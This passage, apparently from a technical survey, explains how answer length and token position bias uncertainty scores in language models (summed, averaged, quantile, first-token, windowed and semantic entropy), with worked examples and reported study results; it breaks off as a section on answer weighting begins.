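Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, isolated the effect of length by padding the model's reasoning. They asked Gemma 4 to answer 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning block, the part of the output where a model works through a problem before answering. They then filled the block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), put the same answer after it, and checked at each of 100 lengths that the answer was still the model's top choice.

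The summed score rose with the padding because every number added a little surprisal. The average surprisal and the mean token entropy moved toward their values for counting. A score that used only the first token hardly changed. The question and answer stayed the same, so a change in the risk of error can't explain these trends. Real answers don't contain thousands of irrelevant numbers, so the experiment shows the direction of each effect but gives little evidence of its usual size.

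In ordinary reasoning text, averaging dilutes the signal over much shorter spans. *ARES* (2025) tested how well token entropy locates the points where a chain of reasoning could branch. Averages over 4 to 8 tokens worked best, and windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal. Single tokens did worse than short windows because their entropy also rose at harmless choices of punctuation and function words.

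Averages over whole reasoning traces still separate correct traces from incorrect ones fairly well, according to *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), but confident tokens can mask many low-confidence stretches. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the related objection that a trace with several difficult choices may have the same average entropy as a straightforward one.

### Why short answers get extreme averages

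An average over a few numbers varies more than an average over many. If token surprisals are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Short answers therefore tend to have both the highest and the lowest average scores, even if token surprisals have the same distribution at every length.

For example, suppose every token has a 5% chance of being doubtful, with a probability of 0.30, and otherwise has a probability of 0.95. The expected average surprisal is 0.109 nats for any length, but the averages spread out very differently:

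| | 4 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| Answers with the lowest possible average (0.051) | 81% | 13% |
| Answers with an average above 0.3 | 19% | About 0.01% |
| Answers with at least one doubtful token | 19% | 87% |

A system that abstains when the average exceeds 0.3 would withhold every short answer with a doubtful token and almost no long answers. Most of the long answers also contain a doubtful token, but a 40-token answer needs nine doubtful tokens for its average to exceed the threshold.

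In this example, a plot of the average score against length would be flat, so a flat trend doesn't rule out length bias. In real text, neighboring surprisals are rarely independent, because an odd phrase can also make the next few words harder to predict. The spread of the averages then shrinks more slowly with length than the formula implies, but averages still vary more for short answers than for long ones.

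### The worst token and other quantiles

Keeping only the highest surprisal, or equivalently the lowest token probability, avoids dilution. However, a longer answer has more chances to contain a very unlikely token. If each token independently has a probability q of falling below some cutoff, the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With q = 1%, the chance that an answer is flagged is 10% for 10 tokens, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. To flag just 10% of 500-token answers, the operator would need a stricter cutoff, one that only about one token in 5,000 falls below. Doubtful tokens often cluster, so the chance rises less steeply with length, but it still rises.

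Gupta and colleagues sort an answer's token probabilities and use a quantile as the score. Quantile 0 is the minimum, and quantile 0.5 is the median. A low quantile such as 0.1 has its own length bias, even though it seems like a compromise between the minimum and the average.

One common convention defines the 0.1 quantile as the value one-tenth of the way up the sorted list, rounding the position up. For an answer of up to 10 tokens, this is the minimum, so with q = 1% it falls below the cutoff in 10% of 10-token answers. In a 100-token answer, it is the tenth-lowest probability, so at least ten tokens must fall below the cutoff, which has a chance of about one in ten million. The score therefore flags short answers more often than long ones and misses isolated mistakes in long answers. If well over 10% of tokens usually fall below the cutoff, the bias reverses and the score flags almost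 every long answer.

Gupta and colleagues found length biases in both directions when they scored French-to-English translations by FLAN-T5 Base, a small Google model, to decide which ones to pass to a larger model. The summed score and the minimum mostly picked out long translations, while the length-normalized score and the 0.8 quantile tended to pick out short ones. Average token probability rose over the course of a translation, so short outputs consisted largely of the less certain early tokens. The minimum picked out some bad long translations because repeated phrases and symbols for unknown characters tended to have low probabilities.

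### Three answers compared

Suppose an ordinary token has a probability of 0.95 (a surprisal of 0.051 nats) and a doubtful token has a probability of 0.30 (1.204 nats). Answer A has 4 tokens and answer B has 40, and each contains one doubtful token. Answer C has 40 tokens, none of them doubtful.

| Answer | Summed score | Length-normalized score | Lowest probability | 0.1 quantile of probability |
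|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 tokens, one doubtful | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B: 40 tokens, one doubtful | 3.20 | 0.080 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| C: 40 tokens, none doubtful | 2.05 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the doubtful token is a date and the small uncertainty about the other tokens concerns only phrasing, A and B are equally likely to give a wrong date, and the system should withhold both and show C.

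No threshold on the summed score can do this, because C scores higher than A, so any threshold low enough to withhold A also withholds C. A threshold of 1.5 correctly withholds B but wrongly withholds C and shows A. Raising the threshold to 2.5 means C is correctly shown, but A is still shown too.

The length-normalized score ranks the answers correctly but separates B and C by only 0.029. A threshold of 0.1 withholds A but wrongly shows B. A threshold of 0.07 gets all three right, but small differences in style would make it fail. If C's tokens had a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.95, its average would be 0.083, higher than B's, even though none of C's tokens would be doubtful.

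The 0.1 quantile flags A but misses B. The lowest probability gives the right result for all three, but only because the example contains no harmless uncertainty. If the first word of C also had a probability of 0.30 because the model could have opened the sentence in several ways, C would have the same set of token probabilities as B. All four scores would then be the same for both answers, and a system using the lowest probability would withhold C as well as B. Distinguishing them requires knowing which token is uncertain and what it contributes to the answer.

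The verdicts also depend on what counts as an error. If every token had to match a reference and each probability were the chance of a match, A would be entirely right 26% of the time, B 4% and C 13%. The summed score ranks the answers in the same order of risk, with A lowest, then C, then B. In this case the score should grow with length, because a longer answer has more tokens that could fail to match.

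### Trends in translation, summarization and arithmetic

Vashurin and colleagues measured how these scores change with length in real outputs. They used eight datasets for translation into English, XSum for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and GSM8K for grade-school math problems that take several steps. They ran base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on all three tasks, and EuroLLM 9B on translation only.

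They took 2,000 random examples from each dataset and fitted a straight line to each score as a function of output length. They rescaled both score and length, so a slope of 0.45 means that the fitted score rises by 0.45 on its rescaled range between the shortest and the longest output. They then used a Wald test to estimate how likely a slope that large would be if the true slope were zero.

| Score | Translation, range over 24 fits | XSum, Llama / Gemma | GSM8K, Llama / Gemma |
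|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.32 |
| Length-normalized score | −0.17 to 0.00 | −0.26 / −0.30 | −0.11 / −0.10 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.28 / −0.32 | −0.10 / −0.09 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Length-normalized predictive entropy | −0.17 to 0.02 | −0.03 / −0.04 | 0.10 / 0.09 |

In every fit, the summed score and predictive entropy rose with length and mean token entropy fell, all significantly at the 5% level. The length-normalized score fell significantly in 22 of the 24 translation fits; the two exceptions were Finnish-to-English. Length-normalized predictive entropy was the closest to flat on translation, where 14 of its 24 slopes were significantly negative and none was significantly positive.

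With 2,000 examples, a test can detect trends too small to matter. On Lithuanian-to-English translations by Gemma, for example, the summed score had a slope of 0.57, while the length-normalized score had a slope of only −0.02, which was still statistically significant. On XSum, however, the averages fell more steeply with length than the sums rose. The scores have different scales, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that dividing by length can add more bias than it removes.

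The slope of a score against length indicates bias only if the risk of error doesn't change with length in the same way. Vashurin and colleagues argue that translation quality is largely independent of length. This is convincing for the summed score, whose slopes are mostly much larger than any trend in quality. It is less convincing for the averages, because the slopes of the three quality metrics ranged from −0.18 to 0.17 across the models and language pairs, about as large as the slopes of the averages. The metrics also sometimes disagreed about whether quality rose or fell with length.

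The results are clearer for arithmetic. On GSM8K, accuracy fell with length (slopes of −0.28 for Llama and −0.19 for Gemma), but so did the length-normalized score and mean token entropy. The averages therefore indicated less uncertainty for longer solutions, even though these were wrong more often. On XSum, an automatic measure of faithfulness to the article rose slightly with length (slopes of 0.06 and 0.13), so uncertainty fell in the right direction, but too steeply.

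Because of these trends, Vashurin and colleagues proposed subtracting the fitted line from each score. This correction depends on the slope keeping its sign, but the slope changes sign in some newer models.

### Why average entropy can rise with length in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before giving a final answer, often over thousands of tokens. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, compared a range of these models on four sets of math problems and found that those with higher mean token entropy wrote longer responses. Vashurin and colleagues found the opposite relationship between mean token entropy and length.

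However, the comparison was between models. If one model is wordier and less certain than another, a plot of average entropy against average length slopes upward across models, even if each model's own longer answers have lower entropy. Question difficulty causes a similar problem within one model, because a hard question can make an answer both longer and less certain.

Stronger evidence comes from repeated answers to the same problem. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that, among correct answers to one problem, longer ones had higher mean and 90th-percentile token entropy than the shortest. *ETR* (2026) reports that reasoning traces tended to be shorter when entropy fell steadily from one step to the next than when it fell less or rose.

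Cheng and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models helps explain the change of sign. For each task, they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. They then computed the correlation between length and entropy per token separately for each prompt, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. The table shows the average correlation before and after tuning.

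| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
| Coding | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.26 → −0.29 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Stories | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 base-model cases and positive in 9 of the 12 tuned ones. Vashurin and colleagues used only base models, so their negative slopes fit this pattern. Cheng and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the sign can change without a separate reasoning phase. They caution that they observed a change after tuning but did not identify its cause.

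The arithmetic of averages narrows down the possible causes. If an answer has n tokens with a mean entropy of h, and the model adds k more tokens with a mean of g, the overall mean changes by

$$\frac{k}{n+k}\,(g - h)$$

The average rises with length only if the additional tokens are more uncertain than the existing ones, so the direction of the length effect depends on what the added text contains.

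Cheng and colleagues found that longer outputs from base models tend to become redundant. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers the average uncertainty per token. Gupta and colleagues also found that the longest FLAN-T5 translations tended to be repetitive.

Reasoning models often write more because they reconsider. *ETR* links high-entropy steps to words such as "but" and "wait", which signal that the model is checking or changing its approach. According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy. Average entropy therefore roughly measures the density of these transition words. If 5% of tokens have an entropy of 1.5 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.075 nats. A longer trace with twice the share of high-entropy tokens averages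 0.15 nats.

A larger share of reasoning tokens can also raise a response's average entropy. Huang and colleagues found higher entropy in the reasoning phase than in the final answer. Suppose reasoning tokens average 0.4 nats and answer tokens 0.1. A response with 200 tokens of each averages 0.25 nats. With 1,800 reasoning tokens and 200 answer tokens, the average is 0.37, even though the average within each phase is unchanged.

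The direction of the length trend also depends on the score. For Vashurin and colleagues' base models on GSM8K, the length-normalized score of the main output fell with length, while length-normalized predictive entropy, which is computed from sampled answers, rose. One possible reason is that sampling sometimes picks an unlikely step, after which the model is more uncertain about what comes next.

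Huang and colleagues also tested the link between entropy and length by training three reasoning models with a reward that penalized high entropy in the reasoning phase relative to the final answer. Average response length fell by 38% for the smallest model and by more than half for the two larger ones, and average accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Training with the same algorithm but no entropy penalty shortened responses by only 8% to 12%. This suggests that the correlation between entropy and length is not just a coincidence, although the models may have lowered their entropy by learning to skip uncertain digressions in their reasoning.

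In Braun and colleagues' padding experiment, thousands of predictable tokens pulled the average toward the low value for counting, so length alone doesn't raise it. More likely, extra branching raises both entropy and length. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* describes this with a simple model in which a step with entropy H has exp(H) effective continuations, for example two when the language model is evenly split between two tokens. The simple model assumes that more continuations make further reasoning more likely, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

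An operator can't safely reuse a length correction from one kind of model on another, because the sign of the trend can change. If mean token entropy falls with length in a base model's translations, subtracting the fitted line raises the scores of long outputs relative to short ones. The same correction would steepen the trend in a reasoning model whose mean token entropy already rises with length.

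## How uncertainty varies with position in the answer and in the prompt

Sums, averages and quantiles of token scores ignore the order of the tokens, so they can't show whether an uncertain token came first or last. A model may also overlook a passage or favor an answer option because of where it appears in the prompt.

### Why a wrong answer can continue with low entropy

Suppose someone asks a model who painted *The Night Watch*. At the first token, the model gives "Rembrandt" a probability of 0.6 and "Frans" 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the system samples "Frans", the model might next give "Hals" a probability of 0.99, which would lower the entropy to 0.06 nats. The model may then add, with equally high probability, that Hals worked in Haarlem.

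Suppose a model answers "Frans Hals" when asked who painted a picture by Rembrandt. The probability of "Hals" is conditional on "Frans", so it measures how well one name follows the other and gives no information about who painted the picture. Nearly all the evidence of the error is therefore in one token, "Frans".

Reasoning text has a similar structure. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined more than a million tokens of model responses and found that only a minority had high entropy. It calls these "forking tokens" because different choices there often lead the reasoning in different directions. Low-entropy tokens often completed a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

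However, many high-entropy tokens have nothing to do with errors. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which soccer players trade positions. Claire should become right midfielder, but the model writes "left", with a probability of 0.77 against 0.22 for "right", and carries the mistake through to its final answer. The final sentence opens with "At", which had a probability of only 0.25 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. "At" has a surprisal of 1.38 nats and "left" only 0.26, so a worst-token score flags "At" instead of the error.

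Wen and colleagues measured how often high token entropy coincides with the first mistake in a response. For each of three small models, they collected 300 responses with errors on a math dataset and 300 on a logic dataset. They ranked the sentences in each response by their highest token entropy. The top 10% of sentences included the first wrong step in 13% to 25% of responses, compared with about 10% for sentences chosen at random. They counted only the first wrong step because the model may be confident in later errors that follow from it.

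Their own method did better, at 34% to 45%. It slightly changes the numerical vectors that represent the preceding tokens and looks for tokens whose probability drops. These changes noticeably lowered the probability of "left" but barely affected that of "At".

### Entropy at the start and end of reasoning

In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy by position while training Qwen2.5 7B on math problems with reinforcement learning. Average entropy was high at the start and end of a response and lower in the middle. They attribute the high entropy at the start to the many possible approaches to a problem, and at the end to uncertainty about the final decision.

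In one experiment, researchers tested how much high-entropy tokens matter by replacing one with the model's most probable alternative. They generated 32 continuations from the original token and 32 from the replacement, then compared how often each set reached the right answer. Replacing early tokens changed accuracy substantially, while replacing late tokens had little effect. Late entropy was still higher in wrong responses than in correct ones, so it can help flag errors even if changing a late token would no longer correct the answer.

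Other measurements show very low entropy at the end of a response. *Learning Where to Look* (2026), which studies a model that reasons about images, reports a mean entropy of 0.229 for reasoning tokens and 0.006 for answer tokens. The coordinates the model used to pick out parts of an image had the highest mean, at 0.522. The measurements differ in model, task and what counts as the end. The last part of a math response can include unfinished work, while the answer tokens may only restate a conclusion the model has already reached.

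Entropy tends to fall between the start and end of correct reasoning. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five models over math solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps. It left out the final step of each solution because that step usually just states the answer, so its entropy reflects formatting. Average entropy fell over the correct solutions and ended lower than in the wrong ones. In three models it also fell over wrong solutions, but in two Qwen3 base models it stayed flat or rose slightly on the harder problems. *ERR+* (2026) also reports that entropy falls more sharply in correct traces, after an exploratory opening.

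This is a form of position bias. A level of entropy that is normal in the opening can be a warning near the end, so one cutoff for all positions will flag too many early tokens or too few late ones. But the pattern is clear only in averages. When Wei and colleagues used the change in entropy at a single step to tell correct steps from first mistakes, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.53, no better than guessing.

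### Falling entropy and correct answers

Falling entropy does not guarantee that a model is getting closer to the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) points out that entropy depends only on the model's own distribution, while correctness depends on an external set of valid answers.

Zhao (2026) tracked uncertainty about the final answer through 300 grade-school math problems in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*. After each reasoning step, Qwen2.5 7B completed the solution five times, and Zhao computed the entropy of the resulting answers. From start to finish, this entropy fell more in wrong solutions (0.68 nats on average) than in correct ones (0.59 nats), because some wrong solutions settled quickly on an incorrect answer.

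How entropy changed from step to step was more informative than its total drop. Solutions whose entropy never rose between steps were correct 68.8% of the time, against 46.8% for the rest. The gap shrank to an average of 9.1 percentage points when Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Ranking solutions from shortest to longest did about as well as the new signal when Zhao averaged the error over all levels of coverage.

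Zhao also measured the calibration error, here the average gap between confidence and accuracy, at each step. The error for a confidence score based on the average log-probability of the step's tokens rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Confidence stayed almost constant while accuracy varied.

Part of this rise may be a length effect, since only longer solutions have an eighth step and longer solutions probably come from harder problems. Zhao's test for a trend across the eight steps was also far from significant (p = 0.45).

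### First-token confidence

If a short answer usually commits to a name at its first token, that token may be enough to score the whole answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this with a confidence score:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H_{t^*}}{\log K}, \qquad H_{t^*} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde{p}_i \log \tilde{p}_i$$

t* is the position of the first token with content, which a program finds by skipping spaces, punctuation and literal prefixes such as "Answer:". The program takes the K = 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and computes their entropy. It divides the entropy by log K, the largest possible value, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives a confidence score between 0 (all 100 tokens equally likely) and 1 (all the probability on one token). The *Night Watch* example has an entropy of 0.67 nats,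 so its confidence is 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang compared this score with agreement among sampled answers on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. To measure agreement, they had the model answer each question once by taking its most probable token at every step, then ten more times with random sampling. A second model grouped the answers by meaning, and the agreement score was the share of the ten samples that meant the same as the first answer. This method requires eleven answers per question instead of one.

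| Dataset and model | AUROC, first token | AUROC, agreement | Correlation of first-token score with length | Same, controlling for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
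| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

The first-token score had a higher AUROC than agreement in all six cases, with a mean of 0.820 against 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the first-token score as matching agreement. The two scores also contain much of the same information. Their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and adding agreement to the first-token score raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

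Gabriel and Wang also computed agreement on the first word alone, which reached a mean AUROC of only 0.752. Like the first-token score, it measures uncertainty about how the answer begins. But ten samples can give only eleven different agreement values, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 made likely words even more likely. Some of the first-token score's advantage may therefore come from using exact probabilities rather than samples.

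The last two columns of the table address length bias. Longer answers had lower first-token confidence, but wrong answers tended to be both longer and lower-confidence, which could produce the correlation by itself. Gabriel and Wang removed the linear effect of correctness from both confidence and length, then correlated what was left. The relationship almost disappeared on PopQA. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.18 and −0.17 remained for Llama and Mistral, so confidence was slightly lower for longer answers even among answers with the same correctness label.

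The score uses only one position, so extra tokens can't change it directly. The remaining correlation must come from the questions or from how the model begins longer answers. For example, a model may split its probability at the first token between a bare name and a fuller phrase.

These results apply to short factual answers. Gabriel and Wang prompted the models to use as few words as possible and give no explanations, and they cut answers off at 32 tokens. Answer length could vary little, so this was an easy test for length bias. They also didn't compare their score with the summed or length-normalized score, which take just as little compute. They warn that their score can't reliably detect false answers that a model gives with high confidence.

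### When the first token isn't the answer

Even in a short answer, the first token may not distinguish between the possible answers. A model that assigns similar probabilities to "The Beatles" and "The Rolling Stones" may give "The" a probability of 0.99 and split its probability only at the next token. Gabriel and Wang's program skips "Answer:" but not "The", so it would give this answer a confidence close to 1.

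Conversational openings cause larger errors. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of identifying six chat models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One method took the most probable option letter at the first token. The other used a classifier to identify the choice in the written response. The two often disagreed because the models opened with phrases such as "Sure" or declined to answer.

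On opinion-survey questions, the choice indicated by the first token differed from the choice in the written response in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for the 7B model, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by the written response and 34.9% when scored by the first token. For Mistral's models, the two choices differed in only 9% to 15% of cases on MMLU. These models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the same mismatch can occur in any model that opens with a stock phrase.

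When a model reasons before answering, neither the entropy of its first token nor that of its final answer is a reliable measure of uncertainty. The first token may be "Okay" or "Let", whose entropy reflects the model's usual phrasing. By the final answer, the model may only be copying the conclusion it reached in its reasoning, which would explain the near-zero answer entropy in *Learning Where to Look*.

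The padding in Braun and colleagues' experiment was counting, which contained no conclusion for the model to copy, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer's first-token score stays informative after real reasoning.

### Scores over windows and final tokens

*Deep Think with Confidence* scores stretches of a reasoning trace. Its basic unit is a confidence score for each token position, the average negative log-probability of the k most probable tokens there:

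$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

Higher values mean more confidence, although a higher negative log-probability usually means less. This is because the formula averages over several candidates, and when one candidate takes almost all the probability, the very low log-probabilities of the others raise the result. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a confidence of 1.97, and an even split gives 0.69.

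A program then averages these values over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A low-confidence stretch affects its window's average equally whether the trace has 5,000 tokens or 50,000. The lowest-group score is the average for the least confident window, the bottom-10% score averages the least confident tenth of all windows, and the tail score averages the last 2,048 tokens.

A longer trace contains more windows, so the lowest-group score has the same kind of length bias as a worst-token score. The tail score also depends on length, because its 2,048 tokens cover all of a short trace but only a small part of a long one.

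*Deep Think with Confidence* tested the scores by having a model write 512 traces per problem and vote on the answer, with each trace's vote weighted by its confidence. On one set of competition problems, a DeepSeek 8B model was right 69.6% of the time with plain majority voting and 69.9% with votes weighted by average confidence. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest scores raised accuracy to 79.5% with the bottom-10% score and 83.9% with the tail score. With GPT-OSS-120B on the same problems, however, this filtering lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 90.5% with the bottom-10% score and 88.9% with the tail score. The paper attributes such losses to overconfidence in wrong answers.

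The gains don't clearly show that local scores beat averages. In the main comparison, average confidence was used to weight all 512 votes, while the local scores were also used to remove most of the traces. When 90% of the traces were kept, the local scores matched the average's 69.9% accuracy on the same DeepSeek test. Voting also compares traces for the same problem, whereas an abstention threshold must compare answers to different problems, whose normal levels of confidence may differ.

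Local scores have had mixed results in direct tests. *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.746 for mean token entropy on a math benchmark and 0.677 for the highest token entropy. Window length can also matter. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the bottom-10% score became worse at separating correct from wrong traces as windows grew from short to moderate lengths, then improved again with longer windows. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found fairly stable results across window lengths for two small models, with 128 tokens usually best. An operator therefore can't assume that a window length chosen for one model will suit another.

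Another option is to combine the average and the peak. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) use labeled answers to fit weights for both.

Uncertainty measured over a window also depends on the kind of text the model is writing. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studied a model that searches for documents before answering. Words the model copied from retrieved documents had an average log-probability 0.50 nats higher than its other content words, so their typical probability was about 1.6 times as high. The gap was 0.61 nats in correct runs and 0.38 in wrong ones. A window full of copied words can therefore have low measured uncertainty even if the model copied from the wrong document.

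### Where the evidence stands in the prompt

A model that receives several documents may use them differently depending on their order. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B 2,000 questions in each of five languages. Each prompt contained 5, 10 or 15 passages, with the relevant one first, in the middle or last. The other passages were random, which probably made them easier to ignore than the related but unhelpful passages a search engine returns.

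Another language model graded the answers. Menschikov and colleagues use "entropy" to mean the length-normalized score of the answer. The table shows the results when the relevant passage comes first, in the middle or last.

| Language | Qwen: accuracy (%) | Qwen: score | Llama: accuracy (%) | Llama: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.1 / 93.7 / 95.1 | 0.095 / 0.098 / 0.096 | 94.5 / 90.9 / 89.6 | 0.224 / 0.225 / 0.228 |
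| Russian | 92.7 / 92.9 / 93.6 | 0.114 / 0.118 / 0.115 | 89.0 / 85.5 / 84.6 | 0.198 / 0.205 / 0.209 |
| German | 61.5 / 60.8 / 63.6 | 0.112 / 0.124 / 0.123 | 62.8 / 52.7 / 52.2 | 0.218 / 0.200 / 0.199 |
| Hindi | 58.3 / 57.7 / 62.6 | 0.076 / 0.080 / 0.081 | 52.3 / 41.2 / 39.2 | 0.286 / 0.280 / 0.280 |
| Vietnamese | 69.3 / 66.8 / 68.9 | 0.107 / 0.113 / 0.107 | 72.7 / 65.2 / 61.8 | 0.278 / 0.293 / 0.303 |

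Llama was most accurate in every language when the relevant passage came first. Qwen was usually most accurate when the passage came last, so the best position depends mainly on the model.

Uncertainty did not reliably rise where accuracy fell. Each row allows three comparisons between positions for each model, or 30 in total. The position with lower accuracy had the higher uncertainty score in 17 comparisons and the lower score in 11, with two ties.

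The uncertainty score fails most clearly on Llama's German answers. Accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points when the relevant passage moved from first to last, but the uncertainty score also fell, from 0.218 to 0.199. The fall in the score is unlikely to be noise, because German and Vietnamese were the two languages in which position had a consistently significant effect on the score for both models. In Vietnamese, Llama's score rose as its accuracy fell.

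Menschikov and colleagues also labeled each passage with a relevance score. The prompt told the model to say it had no answer if no passage was relevant enough. When they labeled every passage irrelevant, including the right one, Llama's accuracy averaged 55% across all languages and positions, against 74% with correct labels. Its uncertainty score also fell slightly, from 0.268 to 0.254. They suggest that the model gave the "no answer" reply with high confidence. The grader counts that reply as wrong, but for an abstention system it is much less serious than a confident false answer.

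The score did respond to missing evidence. With no passage in the prompt, accuracy was low and uncertainty high, and with one relevant passage the reverse was true. A length-normalized score may therefore detect that evidence is missing but not that its position in the prompt is unfavorable.

### Option order

The order of multiple-choice options can also change which one a model favors. Wang and colleagues presented each of 414 opinion questions ten times with the options in different orders, then measured the entropy of the ten choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same option.

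With the least restrictive prompt, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's choices was 1.19 when read from the first token and 0.41 when read from the text. For Llama 2 70B, the values were 0.62 and 0.43. Mixtral, a larger Mistral model, had lower entropy for the first token (0.52) than for the text (0.68). The comparison probably overstates the consistency of Llama 2 7B's written answers, because the model refused up to half of the questions and a model that refuses in every order looks perfectly consistent.

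An example answer in the prompt can shift the probabilities too. Under the first-token method, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", compared with 32% without an example. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so these results show that the choices are unstable but don't measure the risk of error.

Entropy across orders is different from the token entropy within one prompt. Suppose a model favors whichever option comes first. With the options "yes" and "no", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one order and "no" 0.9 in the other. The token entropy is 0.33 nats both times, so each answer looks fairly certain. Averaged over the two orders, each option has a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. For M orders, where the m-th gives the distribution p with the subscript m over the options, the uncertainty that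 a single prompt hides is

$$H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

In the example, this is 0.37 nats. It is zero only if every order gives the same distribution, and it can't be computed from one prompt.

### Why overlooked evidence is a different problem from length

Averaging uncertainty over a long answer can hide a doubtful date, but the date still has a low probability, so a different formula may detect it.

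If a model overlooks a passage in the prompt, its token probabilities may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a prompt begins with a company's old refund policy, which allows 14 days, and includes the current policy, which allows 30, in the middle. A model that relies on the old policy might answer "14 days" with a probability of 0.97 for each token. Uncertainty would then look low whether it was measured by the sum or average over tokens, the least likely token, or the first token. Sampling ten more answers would hardly help, because they come from the same distribution and nearly all of them would repeat the mistake. Moving the current policy to the top and asking again might change the answer and expose the problem, but this requires a second request.

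## How semantic entropy picks up length

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times, ignoring differences in wording. It can't expose evidence that the model overlooks every time. It removes part of the length effect in predictive entropy, because ten long paraphrases of one answer form a single group with an entropy of zero. However, length can still affect the score through the weights on the answers, the test for whether answers mean the same thing, and the number of claims in each answer.

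### The procedure

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on short answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Both versions follow the same steps:

1. Sample k answers to the question.
2. Test whether the answers entail each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
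3. Group answers that entail each other in both directions.
4. Give each answer a weight and add up the weights in each group.
5. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and graded only that one. The semantic entropy score therefore measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, not anything specific to the answer a user would see.

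Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the prompt, and the entailment test's accuracy fell from over 92% at lower temperatures to 61%.

For the entailment test, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program adds the question to each answer, because an answer like "Paris" isn't a claim by itself. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. When people checked 300 sampled results on each dataset, the test was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 for the entailment test.

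If the j-th answer has weight w with the subscript j, the share of group C with the subscript i is

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_i} w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

These shares take the place of p(c | x) in the formula for semantic entropy.

### Three ways to weight an answer

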